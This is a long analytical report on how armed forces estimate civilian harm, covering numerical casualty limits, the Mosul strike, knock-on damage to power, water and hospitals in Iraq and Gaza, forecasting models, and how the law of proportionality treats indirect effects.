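In an interview with Defense Daily, the retired Air Force officer Peter Gersten traced numerical limits on civilian harm to the first day of the war in Afghanistan. On 7 October 2001 a drone crew found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar, but a military lawyer objected that the four people around him might be civilians, and Omar drove away. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. Gersten said they were meant mainly for use against lawyers and other "second guessers". A commander with a limit of six who saw four bystanders could go ahead. If Gersten is right, the limits were first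 meant to permit strikes at least as much as to restrain them. He was, however, recalling events some twenty years later, and he plainly disliked the lawyers' role.

The value varied widely. It was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and, according to Gersten, 30 for Osama bin Laden but typically zero for a low-level commander. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* reports that the coalition's standard in the war against Islamic State was written as "NCV = 0" and that a strike in Hatra, Iraq, violated it. But by April 2016, parts of Ramadi had values of 10 or more, according to a senior defence official in Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016). Defense Daily reports that the value stayed at zero for most targets until late 2016. These accounts are consistent if zero was the default and commanders received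 higher limits for particular places and people.

Asking a higher authority did not necessarily mean closer scrutiny. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15, and said Austin left the decision to him "100 times out of 100". If that was typical, the limit delayed some attacks but stopped few.

The Pentagon removed the values from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had found them neither effective nor useful. Garlasco gave a more specific reason, saying that a limit serves little purpose if nobody knows whether the estimates it applies to are any good. After Austin became defense secretary in 2021, officials discussed whether to restore the values or adopt a measure without numbers. The military continued to estimate civilian harm throughout this period.

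### A 10% chance of 60 deaths

Suppose a force wants to destroy rockets stored in a disused workshop, and its limit is 10 expected deaths. Local families may be sheltering in the basement. The staff put the chance of this at 10%, and if the families are there, all 60 people will die. Otherwise nobody will. The expected toll is:

0.10 × 60 + 0.90 × 0 = 6

The attack is well within the limit, but the estimate of six deaths is an average over many such attacks, and this one will kill either 60 people or none. An attack on a building where six night watchmen are certain to be inside would get the same estimate. A commander who sees only that number cannot tell the two cases apart, although the first calls for finding out who is in the basement and the second for attacking after the watchmen go home.

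The result also depends heavily on a probability that may be little more than a guess. Any probability below one in six keeps the expected toll within the limit. If another analyst put the chance at 20%, the expected toll would be 12 and the decision would go to a higher authority. Over ten attacks like this one, each with an independent 10% chance, the probability of hitting at least one full shelter is about 65%, even though each attack is within the limit.

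Further checking can change the estimate far more than the average suggests. Suppose a day spent watching the entrance would reveal the families 80% of the time if they were there, and would never produce a false alarm. If the watchers see people, the expected toll rises to 60. If they see nobody, the chance of a full shelter falls to about 2%, and the expected toll to 1.3. Staff who accept the estimate of six because it is under the limit of ten have no reason to spend the day watching. The duty to verify and take precautions still applies, and the treaty's words "may be expected to cause" do not require planners to use an average.

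The US worksheet might not produce the figure of six. It estimates how many people are in a building from the building's function, so an analyst who lists this one as a disused workshop could get a figure near zero unless someone reports the shelter.

On 17 March 2017, a US aircraft bombed two snipers on the second floor of a building in Mosul, and more than 100 civilians inside died. The Pentagon concluded that the bomb had set off explosives planted by Islamic State. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. Defense Daily, citing military documents, reports that planners skipped even an informal estimate of civilian harm because the snipers threatened Iraqi troops within 65 metres and earlier observation suggested that civilians were unlikely to be there. The investigating general found that the officer who approved the strike did not know about the civilians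 and would have refused if he had. John Emery, a critic of these estimation methods, called the killing negligent, arguing that civilians were likely to be in such a building and that the harm was foreseeable.

### When a number replaces a judgement

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Jessica Dorsey (2025) treats the cut-off value as one example of a wider habit of translating legal and ethical judgements into thresholds and statistical models. The danger is that decision-makers gradually come to ask whether the expected civilian harm is under the limit instead of whether it is excessive.

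Dorsey traces this habit to the Vietnam War, when the US military used the Hamlet Evaluation System to score how far villages were under government control, partly from measures of enemy presence. The scores relied on subjective reports, some of them manipulated, and did not reflect conditions in the villages. Critics used the term "McNamara fallacy", after Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, for the mistake of treating what can be counted as all that matters. Estimates of collateral damage later shifted from infrastructure towards civilian deaths, and after 2001 drones and software gave military staffs many more things to count. The cut-off values then set a numerical limit on the civilian harm a commander could accept without seeking approval.

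One argument against numerical limits is based on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. A commander with a limit of 10 civilian deaths may come to regard nine as ordinary and stop looking for a way to reduce the number to two. The commander would then seek attacks that fit the limit instead of taking the precautions required by law.

In Dorsey's view, AI extends this through speed and scale. A decision aid can give a commander more targets and forecasts in less time, and its output may look more exact than the evidence behind it. Staff then have less opportunity to ask about the basement that nobody checked.

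The 2015 US instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff offers some support for this argument. Its overview lists five questions that staff must answer before an attack. The last covers both whether the harm would be excessive and whether a higher commander must decide. The instructions for level 5 repeat only the part about the higher commander and call the cut-off value "the primary decision aid". The Hawija emails suggest how this could work in practice. The officer wrote that his staff had spent "hours working and reworking this target just to make the CDE 'executable'" (CDE stands for collateral damage estimate). Reworking a plan may reduce the danger to civilians, but it may also produce an acceptable estimate without reducing that danger.

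Other passages in the instruction support the opposite view. The Joint Chiefs restate the proportionality rule on the same page as the level 5 questions, and elsewhere they warn commanders against treating estimates as "ground truth". The cut-off values were also removed in 2018, which does not fit neatly into a history in which each new technology brings more counting. Dorsey draws on doctrine, history and general findings about how people reason to identify a plausible danger, but does not measure how often commanders fall into it. Reports that Israel used numerical limits in Gaza have made the question more pressing.

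### The case for explicit estimates

A commander without a written estimate must still form some idea of how many civilians an attack will harm. The strongest reply to Dorsey is that this idea may be vaguer, more optimistic and harder to challenge than a number on a worksheet. CICDE (2014), the French forces' joint doctrine centre, takes this view. It calls for a rigorous method whose result helps the decision-maker weigh the risk to civilians against the military advantage, and considers this all the more necessary in cities. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, written by former service members, likewise presents such procedures as key to limiting harm, though the writers concede that their perspective may bias them.

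The Mosul case supports the reply because planners made no estimate at all. If they had entered the usual density for a residential building, they would probably have got a figure above zero, and someone might have asked about it. The figure would still have been far too low, because the method would not have accounted for the explosives or the crowd.

Some advocates for civilians defend the cut-off value too. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that it forces a conversation about what harm is acceptable. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, saw "strong evidence" that lower limits bring better outcomes for civilians. That evidence is hard to interpret because limits were often lowest where few civilians were at risk, such as open desert, and highest in intense urban fighting. A comparison would have to separate the effect of the limit from that of the place. David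 Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected that a limit of zero goes well beyond what the law requires and gives an enemy such as Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

More current population data can also improve estimates. Garlasco was working with a US university on tools that would use combined mobile phone data, instead of an old census, to show when people were in an area. This data could show that a district had filled with displaced people, but it would miss people without working phones.

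The two positions conflict less than they first appear to. Dorsey accepts that decision aids can help prevent violations of the law, and defenders of estimates do not claim that a number can determine what is excessive. A force can also keep the estimate and drop the limit, as the United States did, so objections to the limit are not in themselves reasons to stop estimating. In the workshop example, a commander would learn much more from "a 10% chance of 60 deaths, and a day's watching would probably settle it" than from "6, limit 10".

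### Comparing estimates with deaths

Unlike a hunch, a numerical estimate can also be checked against what happened. A single strike proves little, since finding a basement empty is consistent with a 10% chance that people were inside. But if staff give each of 100 buildings a 10% chance of being occupied, about ten should turn out to have people inside. If thirty do, the staff are underestimating the danger.

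A 2018 study by the civilian harm researcher Larry Lewis and a co-author found that nobody had ever calibrated the US military's formal process for estimating civilian harm against real-world data, Defense Daily reports. A 2010 study for the Joint Staff had already called for such a check. Lewis expected that the process overestimated harm in some cases and underestimated it in others, so better estimates might sometimes allow attacks that the existing method discouraged. He also saw that strikes on buildings repeatedly killed civilians whom nobody had anticipated when approving the attack.

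The nearest thing to a test of pre-strike casualty estimates comes from records that the journalist Azmat Khan obtained by suing the Pentagon. *"Mistakes" in War* (2024), which Khan co-wrote, examines more than 1,300 US military assessments of alleged civilian harm from airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. Many of the files draw on the casualty estimate made before the strike. In the Pentagon's documents, failure to detect civilians was a factor in a fifth of cases. At the sites reporters visited, it was a factor in 37% of the cases the military had accepted as credible, and in nearly three-quarters of all civilian deaths and injuries. The New York Times, which first published the investigation, found that the bombs nearly always hit their targets but the predictions of danger to civilians were often wrong.

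These figures show where estimates fail, but they do not give an overall error rate. The files cover only strikes that led to an allegation, and reporters could not visit a random sample of sites. A fair test would also include strikes after which nobody reported harm. GICHD's study is similarly limited because it does not compare forecasts with results. It infers from the destruction in most of its cases that forces either assessed the likely damage badly or ignored the assessments.

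Even the number of deaths is often disputed. For the same ten incidents, the coalition counted 18 civilians killed, while Airwars found reports of between 45 and 166, according to Responsible Statecraft (2022). An estimate of 20 deaths would therefore seem accurate by the coalition's count but far too low by Airwars's. Garlasco said that US forces rarely sent investigators to the scene or interviewed witnesses, although he had done both for the UN in dangerous areas.

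The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it was generally impractical to measure how well one estimation tool reduces civilian casualties, because so many other factors affect the outcome. Lewis strongly disagreed, but the two were partly addressing different questions. Researchers can check the accuracy of a tool's forecasts with only a reliable count of the dead and injured, but to find out whether the tool saves lives, they would need to know what would have happened without it.

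## How damage spreads through a city's services and why it is hard to forecast

The casualty worksheet leaves out the 80,000 people in the substation case who may lose their water two days after the attack. Humanitarian organizations call this a reverberating effect, meaning harm that follows from an attack's direct damage, such as disease after a water plant loses power. Such harm can begin days after the explosion, reach districts that no bomb fell on, and last until someone repairs the damage.

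### Direct, indirect and cumulative harm

Blast, fragments and falling walls cause direct harm. Indirect harm results when people lose something that the damaged object provided. A patient who dies when a bomb hits the ward is a direct casualty, while one who dies because a dialysis machine has no electricity is an indirect one.

Cumulative harm builds up over several attacks, each of which may do little by itself. The ICRC gives the example of a pumping station that loses its grid power. The loss is much more serious if earlier attacks have wrecked the station's generators and cut the road used to deliver their fuel.

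Professions classify the effects of explosive weapons differently. *Understanding the Reverberating Effects of Explosive Weapons*, a 2016 study by Wille and Borrie for the UN's disarmament research institute, classes blast and fragments as primary effects, flying glass and collapsing buildings as secondary, and the long-term consequences of losing homes, utilities and clinics as tertiary. It counts only the tertiary effects as reverberating. NATO's 2021 handbook on protecting civilians, however, lists lost electricity and water as secondary effects, and weakened government and rising crime as tertiary. A planner who writes "secondary effects" may therefore mean a loss of water supply, while an aid worker may take the term to mean broken windows.

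### From a power line to a hospital ward

The ICRC's account of urban services is based on a 2017 article by Mark Zeitoun and Michael Talhami in the *International Review of the Red Cross*. A service needs hardware such as pumps and cables, people to run and repair it, and consumables such as fuel, chlorine and medicine. Losing any of these can stop the service. An undamaged water plant may shut down because a shell hit the warehouse holding its spare parts or killed its operators.

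When a city loses power, its water pumps and treatment plants stop unless generators take over. Sewage pumps stop too, so waste backs up into the streets, as happened in Aden, Yemen, or runs untreated into rivers. Residents turn to shallow wells, which are easily contaminated in a city, or buy water from uninspected tanker trucks at prices that rise with demand. Diarrhoea, typhoid and cholera can then spread. Hospitals receive more patients just as they run short of light, refrigeration and clean water. Some families move to the next district, where their arrival puts more strain on services.

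How many people lose a service depends largely on where in the network the damage occurs. A burst pipe affects the houses on one street, but a wrecked treatment plant can leave hundreds of thousands of people without water. An ICRC engineer in Yemen recalled in 2015 that when an attack destroyed an electrical substation, all the water installations connected to it shut down immediately. More than 400,000 people and the local hospital lost their safe water supply. In July 2017, an air strike on a single transmission tower in Kunduz, Afghanistan, left around 100,000 households without electricity for a week.

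How long the interruption lasts depends on whether spare parts are available and whether crews can reach the damage safely. Unexploded bombs may keep them away long after the fighting has moved on. In eastern Ukraine, a water system serving 3.5 million people crossed the front line twice. The ICRC cites an estimate that shelling and similar incidents affected water infrastructure near the line about once every four days from 2016, so engineers were repairing a network that was likely to be hit again within a week.

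Zeitoun and Talhami argue that much of this harm is more foreseeable than people think. The ICRC takes a similar view, citing the growing experience of urban war, the many studies of its consequences and better remote sensing. The case of the Yemeni substation supports this view, since anyone with a diagram of the local power lines could have seen which pumps would stop. The argument is less convincing for later effects. Forecasting a cholera outbreak also requires knowing where people will get their water instead, how healthy they are and whether aid will reach them. Even after a war, researchers can disagree widely about how many people died this way.

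### Iraq's electricity system in 1991

Iraq had a modern, highly concentrated power system before the Gulf War. Its 19 generating stations could produce about 9,500 megawatts, nearly twice the peak demand. In early 1991 the US-led coalition blacked out the country with 215 sorties against electrical targets, about 1% of all American sorties. Within a week the Iraqis had shut down what remained of the national grid, according to *Allied Air War Struck Broadly in Iraq* (Gellman, 1991), a *Washington Post* investigation based on interviews with people involved in the targeting. Griffith reports in a study of attacks on power systems for the US Air Force's university that generating capacity fell below 300 megawatts, about 3% of the pre-war level.

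Griffith also saw the results as a prisoner of war in Baghdad. Most of the places where the Iraqis held him had no electricity, but the underground headquarters of military intelligence had light, heating and a working kitchen. Another intelligence building had a generator that the guards turned on as needed. Griffith concedes that this is not definitive evidence, but it suggests that the country's leaders were well insulated from the blackout. A Pentagon study found, however, that losing mains power helped to weaken Iraq's military response. Civilians had much less protection. Hospitals lost power, water purification broke down, and sewage contaminated the water supply.

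At least some planners had foreseen this. One told Gellman that the purpose of attacking infrastructure was "to accelerate the effect of the sanctions" that the UN had imposed in August 1990. Others wanted to damage facilities that Iraq could not repair without foreign help, so that the coalition could demand political concessions in return. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition, said during the war that it never intended to destroy all of Iraq's electrical power, because civilians would "suffer unduly". These accounts of the coalition's intent conflict, but the planner's remark shows that an officer could predict the direction of the harm in 1991 without a computer model.

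The length of the outage was harder to predict. American analysts estimated that each damaged transformer yard would take about a year to repair with Western assistance, and each main generator hall about five years. Baghdad's power officials expected reconstruction to take at least three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gossamer Helps Black Out Baghdad* (1991). Nearly four months after the war, Iraq had restored 20 to 25% of its pre-war generating capacity. Because it had so much spare capacity before the war, this equalled somewhat under half of the old peak demand. The number of wrecked generators is therefore a poor guide to how much electricity people will have, and repair estimates for each part do not show when partial service will return.

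Estimates of the deaths differ far more. In May 1991 a Harvard University team forecast that at least 170,000 children under five would die within a year from the delayed effects of the bombing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *170,000 Iraqi Children Face Death, Health Study Finds*, the team linked the expected deaths to the loss of electricity, which had stopped water purification and sewage treatment and left hospitals unable to treat curable illness.

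Later that year an international group interviewed women in 271 clusters of 25 to 30 households across Iraq, and recorded 16,076 children born since 1985, of whom 768 had died. *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (1992) reports that after the war began, children died at 3.2 times the earlier rate. It estimates more than 46,900 excess child deaths (deaths beyond those expected at pre-war rates) between January and August 1991.

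The survey could not separate the effects of the bombing from those of other events. Iraq had imported about 70% of its food before the sanctions. After the war, Kurds in the north and Shiites in the south rose against the government, which fought back fiercely, and many people fled. Child mortality rose 5.3-fold in the north and 3.4-fold in the south, but only 1.7-fold in Baghdad. The blackout was national, so it does not easily explain these regional differences. The uprisings are an obvious alternative explanation, although Baghdad may also have had more generators and better hospitals. *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991) attributes the rise to a "complex interaction of factors", including shortages of food and medicine as well as dirty water.

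The size of the rise in child mortality later came into doubt. In 2006 the demographer Tim Dyson considered a sharp increase in 1991 almost certain. His paper *On the Death Toll in Iraq since 1990* estimated 670,000 to 880,000 excess child deaths between 1991 and 2003, relying heavily on a large survey that Unicef and the Iraqi government had carried out in 1999. By 2017 he had changed his mind. Three national surveys done after the fall of Saddam Hussein showed only a slight rise in child mortality in 1991 and no sign of a lasting one. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, conclude that Saddam's government rigged the 1999 results to get the sanctions lifted. They think the independent survey of 1991 probably understated mortality before the war and overstated it afterwards.

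The newer surveys have weaknesses too. Older women tend to leave out children who died long ago, and the 2004 survey initially recorded so few deaths that the organizers sent interviewers back to every household. Still, the three surveys broadly agree. If they are right, the Harvard team described the chain of causes correctly but forecast far too many deaths. A force testing a forecasting tool against Iraq would first have to decide which of these figures to treat as true.

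### Projections and deaths in Gaza

In February 2024, during the war in Gaza, a team from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) and Johns Hopkins University projected excess deaths there over the next six months. LSHTM's *Report projects excess deaths due to Gaza crisis* gives 6,550 for a ceasefire, 58,260 if the war continued as it was and 74,290 if it escalated, all assuming no epidemics. The team called these figures projections, "not predictions", because each depended on a scenario that might not occur.

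Injuries would have directly caused most of these deaths. In the worst case, which combined escalation with epidemics, around 85,570 people would have died, about 68,650 of them from injuries, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Humanitarian Health's *8,000 lives hang by a thread due to Gaza’s catastrophic health crisis*. Other causes would have accounted for about 17,000 deaths, a fifth of the total.

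A household survey later provided estimates to compare them with. Palestinian interviewers visited 2,000 households over seven days from 30 December 2024 (Al-Monitor, 2026). *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) used the households' answers to estimate deaths up to 5 January 2025, about fifteen months into the war. It estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths, 8,540 more than expected without the war. The 95% confidence interval for the excess is 4,540 to 12,500, so the upper end is almost three times the lower. The paper also estimated about 75,000 violent deaths, roughly nine for every excess non-violent death.

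A widely quoted 2024 projection in *The Lancet* assumed four indirect deaths for every direct one. Newser's *Gaza Deaths Exceed Health Ministry Estimate* contrasts this ratio with the survey's, but notes that the survey came before the worst of the humanitarian crisis, including a period of famine. Indirect deaths can continue for years after an attack, so a count at fifteen months cannot establish the final ratio. Gaza also had high vaccination rates before the war and continued to receive some aid, which may explain part of the difference. A ratio taken from a war in a country with weak health services could be badly wrong for Gaza.

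The survey also cannot show how many people died because the power failed. Its estimate compares all non-violent deaths with a pre-war trend, so it combines the effects of dirty water, hunger, displacement and closed hospitals. Official records are of limited help. UN Women's *The cost of war in Gaza on women and girls* (2026) reports that the collapse of the health system severely disrupted death registration, so both direct and indirect harm went under-recorded.

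### Calculating how one loss causes another

Analysts of civilian infrastructure have several ways to forecast how a failure will spread. One of the simplest is the inoperability input-output model, which Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang adapted in 2001 from the economist Wassily Leontief's tables of how industries depend on one another's products. Its equation is:

q = Aq + c

Here q lists the fraction of normal function that each service loses, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The list c contains the losses that an attack causes directly. Each coefficient in the table A is the share of one service's loss that passes on to another.

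Suppose an attack takes away 60% of a city's power and damages nothing else. Water depends on power with a coefficient of 0.8. Hospitals depend on power by 0.5 and on water by 0.4. The losses are then:

- Power: 0.60, or 60%.
- Water: 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48, or 48%.
- Hospitals: 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.492, or about 49%.

The hospitals lose nearly half their capacity, although no weapon hit them. Two-fifths of that loss comes through the water supply, so an analyst who considered only their electricity would forecast a loss of only 30%.

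Suppose the pumping stations have generators that cut their dependence on the grid from 0.8 to 0.4. Water then loses 24% and hospitals about 40%. When the fuel runs out, that dependence goes back to 0.8 and the original losses return. If the hospitals' own generators fail at the same time and this raises the hospitals' dependence on power from 0.5 to 0.6, they lose about 55%.

| Situation | Power lost | Water lost | Hospital capacity lost |
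|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No generators at the pumps | 60% | 48% | 49% |
| Generators at the pumps, with fuel | 60% | 24% | 40% |
| Fuel at the pumps runs out | 60% | 48% | 49% |
| Hospital generators also fail | 60% | 48% | 55% |

Each row describes a single moment, so the analyst has to add the timing separately. If the fuel lasts two days, as in the substation case, and the power stays off for ten, the city loses 24% of its water for two days and 48% for the next eight, a total of about 4.3 days' normal supply. If electricians restore the power at the end of the second day, the city loses only about half a day's supply. The repair time changes the loss ninefold, more than any plausible change to the coefficients would.

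The same figures show how the effects of attacks can combine. Destroying the pumps' generators while the grid works does not reduce the residents' water supply. Cutting the power while the generators work reduces it by 24%. Doing both reduces it by 48%, twice the sum of the separate losses. If the generators are destroyed first, staff who assess the power cut using a file from before that attack would forecast half the true loss.

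Services can also depend on each other in a circle. Power stations may need water for cooling, so a water shortage reduces the power supply, which reduces the water supply further. If a 0.1 dependence of power on water is added to the original case, the losses settle at about 65% for power, 52% for water and 53% for hospitals. The general solution, q = (I − A)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix, gives these values directly.

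The coefficients are hard to establish. If the true dependence of water on power were anywhere between 0.5 and 1, the forecast loss of water would range from 30% to 60%, and that of hospital capacity from 42% to 54%. The equation also assumes that losses grow in proportion to the losses that cause them, but real services often have thresholds. A water network may work tolerably at reduced pressure until the pressure drops so low that dirty groundwater seeps into the pipes. Adding the hospital losses from power and water together also counts an operating theatre twice if it lacks both.

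The number of deaths caused by a 49% loss of hospital capacity depends on who needs treatment, what care hospitals can still provide, and how long the shortage lasts. Analysts would need a second model, based on health data, to estimate that number, and that model would have its own uncertainties.

### What machine learning could add

A program could help most by filling in the table of coefficients and keeping it up to date. It could use records of past outages to estimate how much water pressure falls in each district when a particular substation fails. It could compare night-time satellite images to detect which neighbourhoods have gone dark. It could also run the calculation thousands of times with different repair times and fuel stocks to give planners a range of outcomes, which would be more informative than a single figure.

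*Deciding under algorithms*, Geairon's article on an ICRC blog, also uses an attack on a substation as an example. Without such software, in Geairon's account, planners can consider the effects on water and hospitals only in general terms and cannot determine how far the blackout would spread or how long it would last. With it, they could estimate both, as well as what would happen to services in the affected areas. Staff with twenty minutes to decide could not work this out by hand. In the invented case, the software might show them that bombing the transformers would cut off the district's water for weeks, while cutting the line to the command post would leave the pumps running.

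It is unclear how much of this any armed force can do today. Military staffs are known to use formal methods for estimating direct damage, as well as no-strike lists that may include power and water facilities. Some forces bring in engineers who specialize in electricity or transport. Under NATO and American doctrine, planners should consider second- and third-order effects. French doctrine requires particular effort to estimate the consequences of striking a target, such as a power station, that supplies a hospital.

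These instructions do not amount to a forecasting tool. In 2022 the ICRC found that armed forces did not appear to consider indirect effects comprehensively or in a standardized way, and a 2021 US handbook had identified the same gap. The ICRC also found it unclear how far staff consider these effects when they take a power or water facility off the no-strike list so that their forces can attack it. Geairon writes that machine learning tools already project both the direct and indirect effects of strikes. However, Geairon names no system that does so and acknowledges that the military uses and technical details "remain largely undocumented publicly", so the article is better evidence of what such tools might do than of what they do now.

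Civilian tools are much better documented than military ones. Energy companies use software to distribute load across a grid and anticipate cascading failures, in which one overloaded line trips and shifts its load onto the next. Disaster planners simulate how a flood or an earthquake would interrupt services and compare ways of limiting the harm. Geairon suggests that armed forces could adapt these methods to attacks on dual-use objects.

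The adaptation would be difficult. A power company has its own wiring diagrams, live readings from its equipment and control over its repair crews, while an attacking force may have only satellite images, intercepted messages and a pre-war map. Unlike a storm, an attacker can also choose the component whose loss would do the most damage and return to hit the repair crews.

### Why forecasts may fail in wartime

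The first obstacle to forecasting is missing data. Aerial photographs show overhead lines and transformers, but not buried cables, valves or the amount of diesel in a basement tank. If software has no record of a connection, it will usually forecast no effect, which may look the same on screen as a well-founded forecast of no effect. Geairon warns that planners can overlook serious harm in this way without deciding to exclude it.

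Some harm is also hard to include in such a model. Geairon gives the example of a school near a military target. If the attack closes the school, children lose their education, and the neighbourhood may lose a community centre and a temporary shelter. A program that measures harm only in megawatts and litres would leave out these losses.

People also adapt to shortages, often in ways that no database records. They repair cables with improvised materials, share generators and find new supply routes. Aid agencies often depend on informal roads that are missing from official maps. Armies have misjudged such adaptation before. In 1967 American bombing destroyed 85% of North Vietnam's generating capacity, but the government used some 2,000 portable generators and five underground diesel stations to keep power flowing to its priority users. An American intelligence study concluded that the results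 would be less far-reaching than first expected.

Geairon expects gaps in the data to make forecasts of harm too low, but unrecorded adaptation can cause errors in either direction. If residents have set up their own power supply, the next attack on the grid may do less harm than the software predicts. But if that supply comes from a generator in a garage beside a military target, an attack on the target may cut off power to a whole street that the software shows as still connected to the mains. A city's official network diagram becomes a poorer guide to which objects matter as the city relies more on improvisation.

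Population figures become outdated just as quickly. Suppose the district in the substation case takes in another 80,000 displaced people. If the water supply falls by 48%, each person's share falls to about a quarter of normal. The model would still output 48%, because it measures the loss of a service and leaves out the number of people who need it. Mobile phone data would help little in a long blackout, when people cannot recharge their phones.

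The effects of repeated attacks are especially hard to forecast with machine learning, because most recorded power failures happened in peacetime, in networks with spare capacity, full warehouses and crews who could drive to the fault. A long war depletes all of these reserves. A city that recovered from its first blackout in two days may need two months to recover from its fifth, even with the same damage to equipment. The forecast also depends on what both armies will attack next week, and the staff assessing a strike may not know even their own side's plans.

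Finally, developers have few reliable records against which to check a forecast. Wille and Borrie found in 2016 that nobody had systematically recorded infrastructure damage from explosive weapons in published sources, and that there was no standard method for combining the scattered studies of its consequences. They described a prototype sensor, developed by scientists at the CERN physics laboratory, that was no bigger than a shoebox and would record every explosion within two to three kilometres. A network of these sensors could show when and where bombs fell, but someone would still have to find out which homes lost water.

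A proper test of a forecast made before an attack would compare it with records of when each service failed, when repairs were made, and when people fell ill or died. It would also need an estimate of what would have happened without the attack. Few cities at war keep such records, and further attacks have usually changed the network by the time a three-month forecast can be checked. Forecasts of the first effects are easier to test. A force that predicted pumps would stop two days after an attack on a substation could check on the third day and correct its figures for fuel and backup supplies before assessing the next substation.

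## Which indirect effects a commander must weigh

In the substation case, the attackers can foresee that bombing the transformers will stop the district's pumps about two days later. Whether the law requires them to count the resulting illness and deaths depends on how one reads a few words in Additional Protocol I. Robinson and Nohle (2016), legal advisers at the ICRC, argue in *Proportionality and precautions in attack* that foreseeable reverberating effects count both in judging proportionality and in choosing precautions. The ICRC takes the same position. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a research paper for the think tank Chatham House, reaches much the same conclusion but with a stricter test of causation. The US Department of Defense accepts only part of the argument.

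### What "may be expected" covers

The proportionality rule sets no limit of time or distance on the harm that an attack "may be expected to cause". It requires the military advantage to be "concrete and direct", but places no similar restriction on the harm. Robinson and Nohle add that the conference that drafted the treaty in 1974–77 rejected attempts to count only harm close to the target. Egypt's delegate argued that distance should not matter "so long as the link of causality existed".

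They also rely on the treaty's purpose. Articles 51 and 57 both open with a general duty to protect civilians, and other articles give special protection to drinking water installations and dams, arguably because of what happens to people when these are destroyed. The special protections could also support the opposite view, since a critic might say that the drafters needed them because the general rules did not cover such harm.

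State practice also gives some support. In 2006 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed by consensus that the foreseeable effects of unexploded munitions are relevant to proportionality. In a manual published the same year, the US Army told leaders to consider "second and third-order effects". The 2006 agreement is limited evidence that commanders must also weigh the effects of damage to water and power supplies. An unexploded bomblet injures people directly, whereas cholera spreads through a chain of failed services. A state could therefore accept that bomblet injuries count towards proportionality and still dispute whether cholera cases do.

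Lawyers also disagree about how likely a harm must be before it is "expected". The British lawyer Christopher Greenwood argued that it must be more likely than not. Robinson and Nohle reply that a harm with a 40% chance is still foreseeable and should count. Gillard gives a less likely harm less weight but keeps it in the assessment. Greenwood's reading is awkward in the earlier example of the workshop with a 10% chance of 60 people in the basement, because planners could leave those 60 deaths out altogether.

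The text does limit the harm that counts to death, injury and damage to civilian objects, so unemployment and displacement do not count in themselves. Both works include disease under injury. Displacement can still matter indirectly, by adding weight to the destruction of homes or by causing deaths among those who flee. Robinson and Nohle also report a widely held view that an object is damaged when it stops working. On that view, pumps that stop for lack of power count as damaged even though no weapon hit them.

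### When the attack is the cause

Gillard proposes a "but for" test, under which a commander must weigh harm that would not occur without the attack, however many steps lie in between. The one exception is harm that results from somebody else's conduct and does not arise from the attack's physical effects. If the enemy executes prisoners in revenge for an air strike, the attacker does not have to count their deaths. The attacker does have to count the deaths of civilians whom the enemy forces to stand beside the target, because the explosion would kill them. Gillard also counts the deaths that follow when sanctions prevent a country from buying parts for a damaged water plant, because the harm began with the damage, even though those who imposed the sanctions made it worse.

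Suppose the enemy takes the pumping station's emergency fuel for its command post after the blackout, so the district loses its water on the first day instead of the third. Under Gillard's test, this harm still counts if the attackers could have foreseen the theft, because the pumps would not have needed the fuel if the power had stayed on. If the enemy instead shot the station's engineers as suspected informers, their deaths would fall under the exception.

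Robinson and Nohle are less keen on the "but for" test, which they think suits an investigator working backwards from a known harm better than a commander who has to look ahead. In practice the difference is small, because they also require some causal link and use foreseeability to limit it.

### What the commander should have found out

Foreseeability is an objective standard that covers what a reasonable commander would have foreseen, even if the officer in charge did not. Robinson and Nohle cite the legal scholars Marco Sassòli and Lindsey Cameron, who argue that an ordinary person might not realize that destroying electrical facilities cuts off fresh water, but a military commander should. Past wars have made the connection well known. Disputes over how many Iraqi children died after 1991 affect how much weight the harm deserves, but not whether a planner can foresee that water pumps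 will stop without power.

When they joined the Protocol, several states declared that commanders must base their decisions on the information "reasonably available" to them. Gillard calls this a minimum, because an attacker who knows more than could reasonably be expected must use that knowledge too. A 2010 US Army legal textbook, which Robinson and Nohle quote, sets two tests, whether the commander gathered a reasonable amount of information and whether the commander then acted reasonably on it. A careful decision would fail the first test if nobody had tried to fill the gaps in the information.

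How much a commander can reasonably be expected to find out about indirect effects depends on the situation. An officer returning fire to save soldiers cannot be expected to consult a water engineer. A staff with a week to prepare may well have to, as the ICRC's *War in cities* explains, and may also need to find out how pumps, power lines and treatment plants connect. Even under fire, the commander must use the information the staff collected while preparing the wider operation.

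### The American position on remote harms

The Pentagon sets out its reading in section 5.12.1.3 of its *Law of War Manual*, which generally limits the expected harm to "immediate or direct harms foreseeably resulting from the attack". Commanders need not consider "remote harms". The manual's third update since 2015, in July 2023, kept the wording on remote harms. The changes listed in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* concern how to assess information and verify targets.

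The manual's limit on indirect effects is less restrictive than it first looks. Just Security's *The Principle of Proportionality in the DoD Law of War Manual* cites an example from the same section, in which an attack on a power plant is expected to kill or injure civilians soon afterwards because a local hospital loses electricity. Those casualties count even though they are indirect. In 1999 the Pentagon's lawyers had gone further, writing that a commander cannot properly weigh an attack on shared infrastructure without a reasonable effort to discover whether civilians need it for their health and safety.

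The manual therefore excludes "remote" harm without defining the word. The Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein similarly requires effects to be both expected and "not too remote". The United States and the ICRC largely agree if "remote" only means unforeseeable, but if it means late or several steps away, they disagree about most of the deaths that a long blackout would cause. The experts who wrote Harvard's 2009 manual on air and missile warfare could not agree on how far such effects count.

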